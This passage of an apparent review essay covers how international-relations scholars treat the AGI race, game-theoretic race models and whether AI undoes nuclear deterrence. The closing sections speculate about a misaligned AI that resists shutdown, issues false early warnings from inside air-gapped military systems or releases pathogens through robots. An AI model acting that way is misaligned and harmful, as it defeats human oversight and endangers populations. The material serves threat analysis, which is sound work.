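Bengio's most useful point for foreign-policy readers may be that a remedy for one threat can worsen another. Racing to build AGI before an adversary might protect a country from that adversary, but it would leave less time to solve the control problem and concentrate power at home. He also suspects that totalitarian governments, which are poor at correcting their mistakes, might let a rogue system emerge by accident.

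Perry World House and RAND brought the subject to established international relations scholars. Their September 2025 volume on the AGI race contains an introduction and five commissioned papers. Sarah Kreps argues that the uncertain period before AGI arrives is more dangerous than AGI itself. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, fears that haste will end in accidents, misuse or war. Karl Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI may matter as much as its real abilities. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. James Fearon doubts that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence.

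The project advanced the study of AGI more than the study of loss of control. As Perry World House and RAND explain, the papers generally use "stability" to refer to conflict between states, which leaves little room for conflict between people and a machine. The introduction has a section headed "The Problem of Control", but it is about how states might deter attacks on one another's AGI projects and restrain the race. Brundage's warning about corner-cutting comes closest to the AI researchers' concern.

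The RAND initiative behind the volume draws on gifts made or recommended by Open Philanthropy, Longview and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, and the range of opinion in the volume supports this. But the scholars wrote because they were commissioned, so the volume is weak evidence that the discipline was turning to AGI of its own accord.

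Perry World House held a conference on AI on 6 and 7 October 2025. According to Henry and Shattuck, experts there expected AGI to emerge gradually and to reinforce existing patterns of power. They recommended fitting it into existing strategic frameworks "rather than inventing entirely new theories". Participants complained about vague definitions of AGI, shifting criteria and a shortage of evidence-based tests. In a survey before the meeting, the organisers asked eight questions, including how soon a company would build AGI and which country would get there first, but none about whether anybody would be able to control it.

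One of the essays published with the conference report takes AGI seriously but never reaches the problem of controlling it. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) declines to judge how likely AGI is, because he studies war, not computing. He asks instead what AGI would do for a state that had it. He argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose, because good opponents make themselves unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a genius wins no more often than a child against someone who chooses at random. Weisiger adds that Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a gamble. An AGI might have found the best gamble available, but it could still have failed.

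Throughout the essay, Weisiger describes an AGI that has blind spots but no aims of its own. The argument also applies to misaligned AI, though Weisiger does not mention this, because the friction that limits a state armed with AGI would also limit an AGI that turned on the state. That friction would protect people less against a system they had already put in charge of their weapons.

In the same collection, Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to follow the path of earlier innovations that do not work by physical force. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype about military AI, especially among technologists. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Dispatch commentary also published on the CNAS website, starts from the same premise as Weisiger, that nobody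 knows whether AGI is possible, but concludes that policymakers should still prepare for the worst outcomes, including a system that escapes human control.

The largest academic collection so far is *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), eighteen chapters edited by Hal Brands, a historian of American foreign policy at Johns Hopkins University. In the opening chapter, *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Ahmed and Chorev (2026) discuss states' growing wish to depend less on one another, which they think AI will frustrate. Scharre wrote a chapter called "The AGI Moment". The publisher's description, which the bookseller Woodslane reproduces, lists instability, escalation and misuse among the new challenges.

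Amer Alnajar, who reviewed the book for the *Journal of Peace Research*, quotes Brands's central claim that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". Another contributor, Mark Leonard, undercuts this claim by arguing that AI will become a commodity and that whoever moves first will lose the lead. Alnajar concludes that if the lead cannot last, it cannot provide lasting stability. Misaligned AI poses a different problem for Brands's claim, because the United States could keep its lead over China and still lose control of the system that gave it the lead. Alnajar also notes that the book has no contributors from China, India or elsewhere in the Global South, so its range of opinion is limited to the Atlantic policy world.

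By 2026 some institutes had made the subject part of their regular work. RAND has a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, whose researchers study defence planning, deterrence and great-power conflict in "AGI-enabled worlds". CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) is a working paper on alignment and national security, whereas Danzig's 2018 report for the same think tank dealt with accidents. Governments also took an interest. A 2025 workshop by the Centre for International Governance Innovation and Canada's Privy Council Office produced *AI National Security Scenarios*, which lists six risks. One is "loss of control to rogue superintelligence", and another is the gradual displacement of people from decisions, which could happen even with obedient machines.

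However, the word "control" does not always refer to control of AI systems, so each use needs checking. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers. The phrase describes the competition, so it does not indicate whether Ferguson fears losing control of AI itself.

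### Military colleges

Writers at American military colleges have taken more extreme positions than most civilian scholars. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press, 2026), Ben Zweibelson argues that no conventional strategic framework can contain AGI, and proposes a new philosophy of war called "techno-eschatology". Officers commonly learn that technology changes the character of war but not its nature. He doubts this will hold once machines understand war in ways their designers cannot follow.

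The article opens with a story set in 2030, in which governments have ruled that no AGI may harm a human being. An American AGI persuades its leaders to give it all their defence systems, a Chinese AGI treats this as a threat, and the two destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology. Neither directly harms anyone, but people are left living as they did in the seventeenth century. The story illustrates misalignment well because both machines obey the wording of the rule but defeat its purpose.

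The article is less reliable as evidence. It uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" as synonyms, which leaves out the question of how one would lead to the other. It also reports that one in three experts in a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom believed AI would harm or eliminate humanity. In fact, the experts gave, on average, about a one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Zweibelson wants the "Free World" both to win the AGI race and to avoid the dangers that would face any winner, which is hard to defend if AGI is as impossible to contain as the article maintains.

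Lacey, who has taught at the Marine Corps War College, published *Humanity's Last Order* six months later and drew almost the opposite lesson. Both expect machines to fight faster than people can think. Zweibelson concludes that officers may lose control of the war and of the machine, while Lacey concludes that they must understand war deeply enough to give the machine good instructions before the fighting begins. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, takes a more familiar approach and examines how well the history of nuclear weapons prepares strategists for superintelligence.

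AI has also become a subject in civilian teaching. In October 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations held a *Global Affairs Expert Webinar* on AI and geopolitics for university teachers and students. Kreps, a former Air Force officer, began with her experience of how armed forces took up earlier technologies.

### Why the magazines moved first

Slow peer review is the easiest explanation for the gap between *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 and the preprints of 2026, but it explains a shortage of journal articles in 2024 much better than one in late 2026. An article can take two years to get from submission to print, so a scholar who started work after ChatGPT's release might have published in 2025. Scholars with earlier work to build on could move faster, as Payne did with a 2024 article on human and artificial strategists in *International Studies Review*.

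Method probably matters more, because journal referees want cases or data and no AI has ever taken over a state. The Perry World House conference asked for "testable, data-driven analysis", which is hard to produce for an event that has not happened. But security scholars have studied nuclear war for decades through formal models, near misses and war games. Jacquelyn Schneider's chapter in the Brands volume uses war games and experiments to study AI and escalation, and finds that fear is much less likely than anger or overconfidence to make people strike first. Someone could design a similar game in which one side's AI stops following orders.

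The authors' backgrounds best explain the early start. Suleyman had founded AI companies, Bengio is a computer scientist, and Goldstein had been a managing director at a technology investment firm. A magazine editor can ask them for an essay because readers want to know what they think. To publish in a journal, they would have had to engage with a long theoretical literature that they had no particular reason to read. Even among the preprints, two of the three people who wrote the Rendall paper are philosophers.

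Doubt seems the best explanation for why the discipline was slow to follow. Lindsay and many of the conference participants had heard the warnings and did not find them convincing, and a scholar who thinks AGI is hype has little reason to spend years on an article about losing control of it. Doubters also wrote in foreign-policy magazines. Horowitz set superintelligence aside in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2018 because he thought it was too far off, and in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 because he thought pursuing it had become a costly distraction.

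## Racing, the security dilemma and the risk of losing control

Rendall and colleagues fear that the pursuit of superintelligence, which Horowitz calls a distraction, might succeed. In their October 2026 paper, they argue that if the United States and China race to build it, the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and both countries might lose control of the AI. Scholars of international relations have studied defeat and war since Thucydides, but Rendall and colleagues take the risk of losing control from AI research.

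### The argument premise by premise

The argument has six main premises:

1. AGI may arrive within decades or sooner, and superintelligence may follow quickly, because AI that helps with AI research would speed up work on its own successors. (AI research)
2. The first state to build superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others. (Mostly AI research)
3. States that believe this will fear coming second, which puts them in a security dilemma. (International relations)
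4. A race makes war more likely, because it leaves less time for decisions in a crisis and makes each side less sure how strong the other is. (International relations)
5. Nobody knows how to ensure that a superintelligent system has the goals its makers intended, and a system with other goals would probably seek power and resist correction. (AI research)
6. Building AI without solving this problem is quicker than solving it first, so states racing under anarchy will neglect safety. (Both)

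Scholars have held the premises about war the longest, namely that shifts in power cause wars and that states may fight when they disagree about who would win. AI makes such disagreement likely because tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong, whereas an analyst can count a rival's missiles. Two governments could therefore both go into a crisis expecting to win.

The premises about AI are less certain. Developers reward a system for its behaviour in training without knowing the reasons for that behaviour, and many goals could produce the same good behaviour until circumstances change. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent thought power-seeking AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2043. But Rendall and colleagues also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

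James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define an intelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their answer is a good reason not to dismiss superintelligence, but it doesn't help estimate how likely the danger is.

Most of what is new in the paper depends on the sixth premise, which connects the two fields. Bengio had already warned that a race leaves less time to solve the control problem. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would divert money from safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Because no regulator has authority over states, the outcome may depend on whoever is least careful. A 2020 study counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and the people behind several of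 them dismissed safety concerns.

### The Manhattan Trap

Someone who doubts the AI researchers' premises can still reach a similar conclusion. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions of those who advocate racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They then ask what would happen if the United States started a project modeled on the Manhattan Project.

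Katzke and Futerman think China would see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence and might attack it. In their view, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely because it would need enormous data centres. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety. China could also eliminate the American lead by stealing the research, and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

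If the same assumptions hold, losing control is also more likely. A gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability. Control is hardest during a sudden jump, because methods that worked on one system may fail on a much more capable one that appears soon afterwards. Losing control would also be worst with a system that could defeat every army in the world. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall. They claim only that people who expect a larger advantage from AI should also expect more danger.

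If the United States did keep control of the AI, a few people in a company or a security agency would have a weapon they could use to overthrow the democracy it was supposed to protect.

This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race for military dominance, but a much weaker one to someone who wants better AI for ordinary economic reasons. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

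They also call the race a trust dilemma, a game in which each player does best by copying the other. They reject the usual description of it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Their example gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best in every case, but the text makes clear which game they mean.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back as long as it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so verification would not have to be perfect.

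*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also objects to describing the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that people overestimate the gains from racing and forget that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

The trust dilemma depends on two assumptions that a critic could deny. The first is that states want security more than dominance. A government that valued dominance for its own sake might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again. The second is that states could recognise a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman admit that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian uses look alike, but they expect a superintelligence project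 to be recognisable by the size of its data centres. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who developed the theory of arms control that Katzke and Futerman use, are less hopeful and place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in the collection from Perry World House and RAND. If a company trains its commercial products in the same buildings where it works towards superintelligence, a satellite photograph won't show which it is doing.

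### Two models of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how much safety teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

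In the model, a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds another team's success. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety slightly has a better chance of winning, but it also runs a higher risk if it would have won anyway. When no team knows how capable anyone is, these effects balance at

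safety = μ / (e × n),

where μ is the range of possible capability, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. Safety cannot go above 1. With two teams, full enmity and a capability range of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it rises to 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. A larger μ also helps, because cutting corners gains little when skill decides the race.

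Surprisingly, the chance of disaster in the two-team example rises from 50 to 67 per cent if both teams know their own and each other's capabilities, since teams that discover they are close have a reason to cut corners. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a later model in which rivals who learn that they are far apart may compete less, so information can reduce the danger as well as increase it.

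Armstrong and colleagues take it for granted that everyone is racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, ask when a country would choose to race at all. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for all the shared dangers, including loss of control. A cautious country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a fast one. Abraham and colleagues show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

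(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing 20, and a cautious country beats a fast one 10 per cent of the time. Accelerating then raises the chance of winning by 40 percentage points, and winning is worth 80 more than losing, so the gain is 32. If leaders put the shared harm below 32, both countries race. Above 32, mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable, so each country has to guess what the other will do, as in the trust dilemma.

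Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated game in which the countries choose again each round, and each round carries some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. If cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. That suggests governments would find it easiest to agree while AGI still seems far off, when they also have the least reason to try. Root (2026) uses another RAND model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

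### A worked example

The RAND study assumes that one fast country creates all the danger and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two fast countries were more dangerous than one, and an example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose again that winning is worth 100 and losing to the rival 20, and that loss of control is worth 0. The chance of losing control is 5 per cent if both states are cautious, 15 per cent if one is fast and 30 per cent if both are. A fast state beats a cautious one 90 per cent of the time, and two states moving at the same speed have even chances. If one state is fast and the other cautious, there is an 85 per cent chance that one of them keeps control. The fast state's expected payoff in that case is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92, so its overall expected payoff is 0.85 × 92 = 78.2. The table gives a state's expected payoff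 for each combination, first with loss of control worth 0 and then with it worth minus 300.

| Own choice | Rival cautious (loss of control = 0) | Rival fast (loss of control = 0) | Rival cautious (loss of control = −300) | Rival fast (loss of control = −300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 57 | 23.8 | 42 | −21.2 |
| Fast | 78.2 | 42 | 33.2 | −48 |

If leaders value loss of control at 0, each state does better by being fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race, and each ends up with 42 when it could have had 57. If leaders value loss of control at minus 300, caution is better whatever the rival does. The two cases differ only in the leaders' values, not in the technology or the odds.

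The first set of values puts defeat by the rival four-fifths of the way down from victory to the loss of human control. A state with those values would join a race even if doing so raised the chance of losing control from 15 to 60 per cent. Some leaders might think this way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials could come to reason like people who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War. If loss of control is instead valued at minus 300, defeat is only a fifth of the way down. Leaders could therefore become cautious either by fearing AI more or by fearing each other less, which Armstrong and colleagues call lower enmity.

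Between about minus 121 and minus 212, the example becomes a game of chicken, in which each state wants to be fast if the other is cautious and cautious if the other is fast. A moderate fear of AI might therefore lead governments to compete dangerously, by trying to frighten each other into slowing down.

Leaders may also disagree about how bad losing control would be. If one government values it at minus 300 and the other at 0, the first is cautious, while the second races and probably wins. The chance of losing control is then 15 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if both raced and 5 per cent if neither did. A campaign that persuaded only one government of the danger would make the world safer but weaken that government's country, so the government might not stay persuaded for long.

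*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more basic challenge to the idea that fear restrains states. In its model, players race however large the catastrophe would be. A small change to the worked example produces a similar result. Suppose the chance of losing control is 30 per cent as soon as anyone races, whether or not the other state joins in. A state whose rival is racing then faces the same risk whatever it does, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect its decision, and it races. Fear of losing control restrains a state only if its leaders believe that their own racing adds to the danger.

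### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House and RAND collection that slowing down has dangers of its own. The security dilemma is worst when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend, and a slow approach to AGI would prolong that uncertainty. She points to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI came quickly, and governments could follow its progress through published tests and the size of computing centres, they would have less time to misjudge each other. AGI might then help keep the peace by letting leaders simulate a blockade or sanctions and see how the other side was likely to react.

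Miles Brundage draws a different lesson from the Cold War. The superpowers reached a fairly stable balance only after years of diplomacy and thought about deterrence, and they might not have that long with AI. Companies are also already cutting corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a policy that allows them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. In 2023, companies sometimes held a finished model back for months, but by 2025, when Brundage wrote, outside testers often had only days or weeks. He allows that testing may have become more efficient. But in that case companies should have caught more faults before release, and OpenAI still had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

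They disagree partly about timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so going faster could remove a long period of uncertainty. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027, AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and speeding up would mostly reduce the time for safety work.

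Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, and she admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy. Even if states were open, the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that close rivals might respond by cutting safety further. Her strongest point is that ambiguity can cause wars, but that is a reason for more openness however fast states develop AI.

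Loss of control hardly appears in her account. She describes AGI as an engine of prediction rather than an artificial person, and the failures she considers are mainly errors in what it tells people. If leaders relied on a misaligned system for advice in a crisis, it would be well placed to mislead them.

### Using a lead to buy time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cited the risk of misalignment as a reason to race. He wrote in June 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that if the United States were well ahead of China, it could use part of its lead to work on safety at the critical moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In his view, a country level with its rival could not risk a pause.

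Armstrong and colleagues' model supports his view of what a lead does. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals the size of its lead divided by enmity, so a large enough lead allows full precautions. Similarly, in the worked example, a fast state that got ahead of a cautious rival would raise its payoff from 78.2 to 87.4 if it could slow down and bring the risk back to 5 per cent.

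The lead is difficult to get because both countries want it and only one can have it. If they race at the same speed, neither has a lead to use. The added benefit of leading also makes racing more attractive to each of them. The lead might not last either, since Brundage cites RAND research which found that the leading companies were years away from being able to stop a determined state from stealing their work. A Lowy Institute commentary adds that Chinese laboratories follow American ones closely enough to reach superintelligence soon after them.

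Rendall and colleagues add that China would have to let the United States pull ahead without starting a war, and that the American government would have to care about safety once it had the lead. They see little sign that the Trump administration does. The plan therefore works best for a country that is already far ahead and whose leaders want to slow down.

### Whether there is a race

This matters less if China isn't trying to build superintelligence. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his view that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

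According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears date from 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan was about AI in general, but American technology companies began to cite competition with China to avoid regulation. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises Washington for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

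Rendall and colleagues largely agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh, but they say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public", and they mention an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. American policy also gives mixed evidence of a race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and The Wire China notes reports that the Biden administration restricted chip exports partly to secure a lead in AGI. But the Trump administration has since let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

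China's intentions matter more if the two countries face a trust dilemma than if they face a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, American leaders would race even if they knew that China was holding back. In a trust dilemma, knowing this would give them a reason to stop, and a mistaken belief that China was racing could start the race they feared. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is therefore most useful if Katzke and Futerman are right that the countries face a trust dilemma.

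Companies can race whether or not governments do. Brundage's examples of corner-cutting all come from competition between firms. The leading firms are American, so the US government could set safety standards for all of them. Rendall and colleagues note that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, argue that it would help competitors. Belief in a race with China can therefore make loss of control more likely even if China does nothing.

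Rendall and colleagues want governments to do more safety research and share the results, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. Sharing would help whether or not China is racing. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a better lock does not make a bomb more powerful, whereas a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful to an army.

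## Whether advanced AI undoes nuclear deterrence

The fear of coming second in a race to superintelligence makes the most sense if the winner could dominate the loser. James Fearon doubts that the winner could dominate a nuclear-armed loser. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the 2025 collection from Perry World House and RAND, he argues that even a state with superintelligence could not safely invade a rival that has nuclear weapons.

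### The nuclear revolution

A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. The nuclear revolution is the thesis that conquering a nuclear state becomes irrational once both sides have a secure second strike. Like Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, Fearon cares less about the size of the bombs than about the fact that they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

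North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a great power. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but can neither depose Kim Jong Un nor make him give up his arsenal. Fearon concludes that even if AGI made a country enormously rich, it could not use that wealth to conquer a nuclear state.

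Nuclear states can still fight each other. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which strength counts. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about what is at stake, as Kim presumably does about staying in power.

### Why a disarming strike stays out of reach

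To undo nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to give its owner either a first strike that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time, and thousands of separate steps would have to go right.

As an invented example, suppose a strike must destroy 200 weapons and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 200 is only 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each it rises to 82 per cent, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance of retaliation. The attacker also wouldn't know which figure was right, because nobody can rehearse a strike on another country's submarines. An AGI could run simulations, but Fearon points out that they would depend on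 assumptions nobody could check.

Fearon also makes Weisiger's point about unpredictable opponents. If a general chooses between two routes by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the route before the order goes out. A perfect prediction of the toss might be physically possible, but the AI would not have the information it needed.

Fearon relies partly on Edward Geist's *Deterrence under uncertainty*, a 2023 book on AI and nuclear war. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's (2025) review of the book, explains Geist's two reasons for doubting that better sensors and computers will expose hidden weapons. The first is that some of the data will be false, and a computer cannot get a theory of what to distrust from the same data. The second is computational complexity. Each new sensor rules out some mistaken pictures of the battlefield but adds to the work of combining the data, and that work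 can grow faster than the available computing power.

Lin notes two gaps in the argument from complexity. The argument applies to the worst possible case, which a commander may never face, and an approximate answer often takes far less computing than an exact one. These gaps seem to matter less for a nuclear strike than for most problems. The side that is hiding can add decoys to bring the problem closer to the worst case, and an attacker whose approximate answer missed one submarine in ten could lose several cities.

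Lin also stresses that a threatened state would respond. It knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test countermeasures against them. AI would also help the state respond by creating what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines". In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of Geist's book, Karadeniz (2025) counts these among the book's most inventive ideas. The Modern War Institute essay on superintelligence gives examples of this use of AI, including fake images in a satellite feed and underwater robots that imitate a missile submarine.

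### Why a perfect defence stays out of reach

Fearon thinks defending against missiles is even harder, because attackers can overwhelm defences with decoys or use weapons that change course unpredictably. Attackers can also avoid using missiles. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders, so a state that feared a perfect missile shield might hide small nuclear devices in the other country in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that travels long distances by itself, apparently in part out of concern about American missile defences.

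Fearon makes a good case that deterrence would survive, but some of his remedies would make the world more dangerous. Other people could get hold of bombs hidden in foreign cities, and nobody could call back a missile that needs no contact after launch. He acknowledges that restoring a second strike might involve a risky arms race. Timing is also a problem, because new submarines take years to build. Fearon expects AGI's owner to face similar delays in its own factories, but those delays would not hold up a cyberattack. To guard against one, he proposes disconnecting nuclear command systems from outside networks more rigorously ("air-gapping") and protecting their radio links with codes on paper. He would "be surprised" if no such method worked, but he does not demonstrate that one would.

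He also accepts that AGI could have some military uses. It might, for instance, help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, so an AI lead could still have some value under his argument.

### Calvinball and the gorillas

Fearon complains that people who discuss AGI often play "Calvinball", the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. When someone suggests that AGI could hack a rival's nuclear command, he answers that the rival can air-gap it, and they reply that perhaps AGI could brainwash the officers inside. He admits he has no answer to that, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be "even a top-five problem" in such a world. He argues that if AGI can do anything physics allows, no policy can protect against it. The only rational course would then be to destroy AI research everywhere. Racing to build AGI would make no sense, because nobody could trust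 even their own government with such power.

This is a fair complaint about arguments for racing, but it is a weaker reason to discount superintelligence. As the virus example from Rendall and colleagues showed, a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They also compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

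The comparison is a little unfair to Fearon, who responds to the difficulty by listing things that no intelligence could do. Limits set by physics and mathematics hold however clever the person listing them is. But the list can rule out only the methods it covers. A gorilla might correctly work out that no human could outwrestle it and still not think of a rifle. Fearon's limits count strongly against the disarming strikes that strategists have imagined, but less strongly against the general claim that superintelligence could find some way to undo deterrence.

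### Weapons in many hands, and a silence

Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups. He writes that if AGI let anyone design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. He also expects AGI to help people make chemical and perhaps radiological weapons, and run propaganda campaigns that leave societies too distrustful to act together. The United States and China might cooperate against such weapons, as the superpowers did against the spread of nuclear weapons, but the same biology is also used to make medicines and is hard to monitor.

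He then goes through the five national security problems that Mitre and Predd listed. He considers a sudden wonder weapon and a general shift in power too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. He wants more attention paid to the risk of non-experts getting weapons of mass destruction. On the fourth problem, artificial entities that act with their own agency, he says only that he does not have "considered views".

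Fearon may simply be acknowledging the limits of his expertise. He has spent his career studying conflict between people, and his editors had asked about a race between states. He also admits ignorance elsewhere in the chapter, for example about how much nuclear forces depend on certain radio signals.

However, his vocabulary suggests that the framework also made the question easy to leave out. The AGI in the chapter usually has a "master". He uses "escape" for the danger that people might get unregulated access to AI and invent malicious uses for it, whereas an AI safety researcher would probably take the word to mean that the system itself escapes. His theory explains a crisis by what each side wants and what it could lose. He can make a reasonable guess about what Kim Jong Un wants, but nobody can yet do the same for a misaligned system.

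Scholars using this framework can still ask about loss of control. Karl Mueller, who uses similar deterrence theory in the same collection, considers in a footnote whether AI might take control of military forces and start wars by itself. He sets this aside as unlikely and avoidable, at least in the near term. Readers therefore cannot infer from Fearon's silence how likely loss of control is. His conclusion that the race does not warrant "present-day panic" is about what a rival state could do with AGI.

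### Whether the same limits bind a misaligned system

The physical limits would bind an AI whatever its goals. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties grow until the future becomes unpredictable, and that no amount of intelligence can remove uncertainty at the scale of atoms. But when the piece appeared on the blog LessWrong, a reader replied that an AI could fall far short of omniscience and still far exceed people. The reader imagined a system equal to 10 trillion very capable humans working together at 100 times normal speed, which still could not predict a private coin toss.

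Uncertainty about whether a first strike would work might restrain a misaligned AI system less than it restrains a government. A government holds back because retaliation could destroy its cities. The system would have no cities to lose, though it would need power stations and computers that a nuclear war might destroy. If it expected its makers to shut it down, a strike with even a small chance of success might look better than waiting.

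A misaligned AI might also not need to disarm anyone. Air-gapping protects a command system from outside hackers, but not from a misaligned AI that the armed forces have installed inside it. An AI that assesses early warnings could start a war by issuing a false one. Defenders also have to know they have an opponent before they can take countermeasures, and Geist expects them to use AI to develop those countermeasures. A misaligned AI used for this work would have the locations of the real submarines.

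Fearon's point about organisation, which resembles Weisiger's about friction, applies better to a misaligned system. Building even a brilliantly designed weapon takes factories and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. A misaligned system would have no legal authority to give those people orders, so they would slow it down for as long as it depended on them.

The chapter's discussion of biological weapons may apply to misaligned AI better than the rest does. Fearon suggests that states rarely use these weapons because of mutual deterrence, treaties and the difficulty of keeping their own people from getting sick. The last reason does not apply to a machine, which cannot catch the disease. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an uncontrolled AI that takes over robots and uses them to release several pathogens. None of the mechanisms in Fearon's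 account of nuclear deterrence would prevent this.

### What leaders believe

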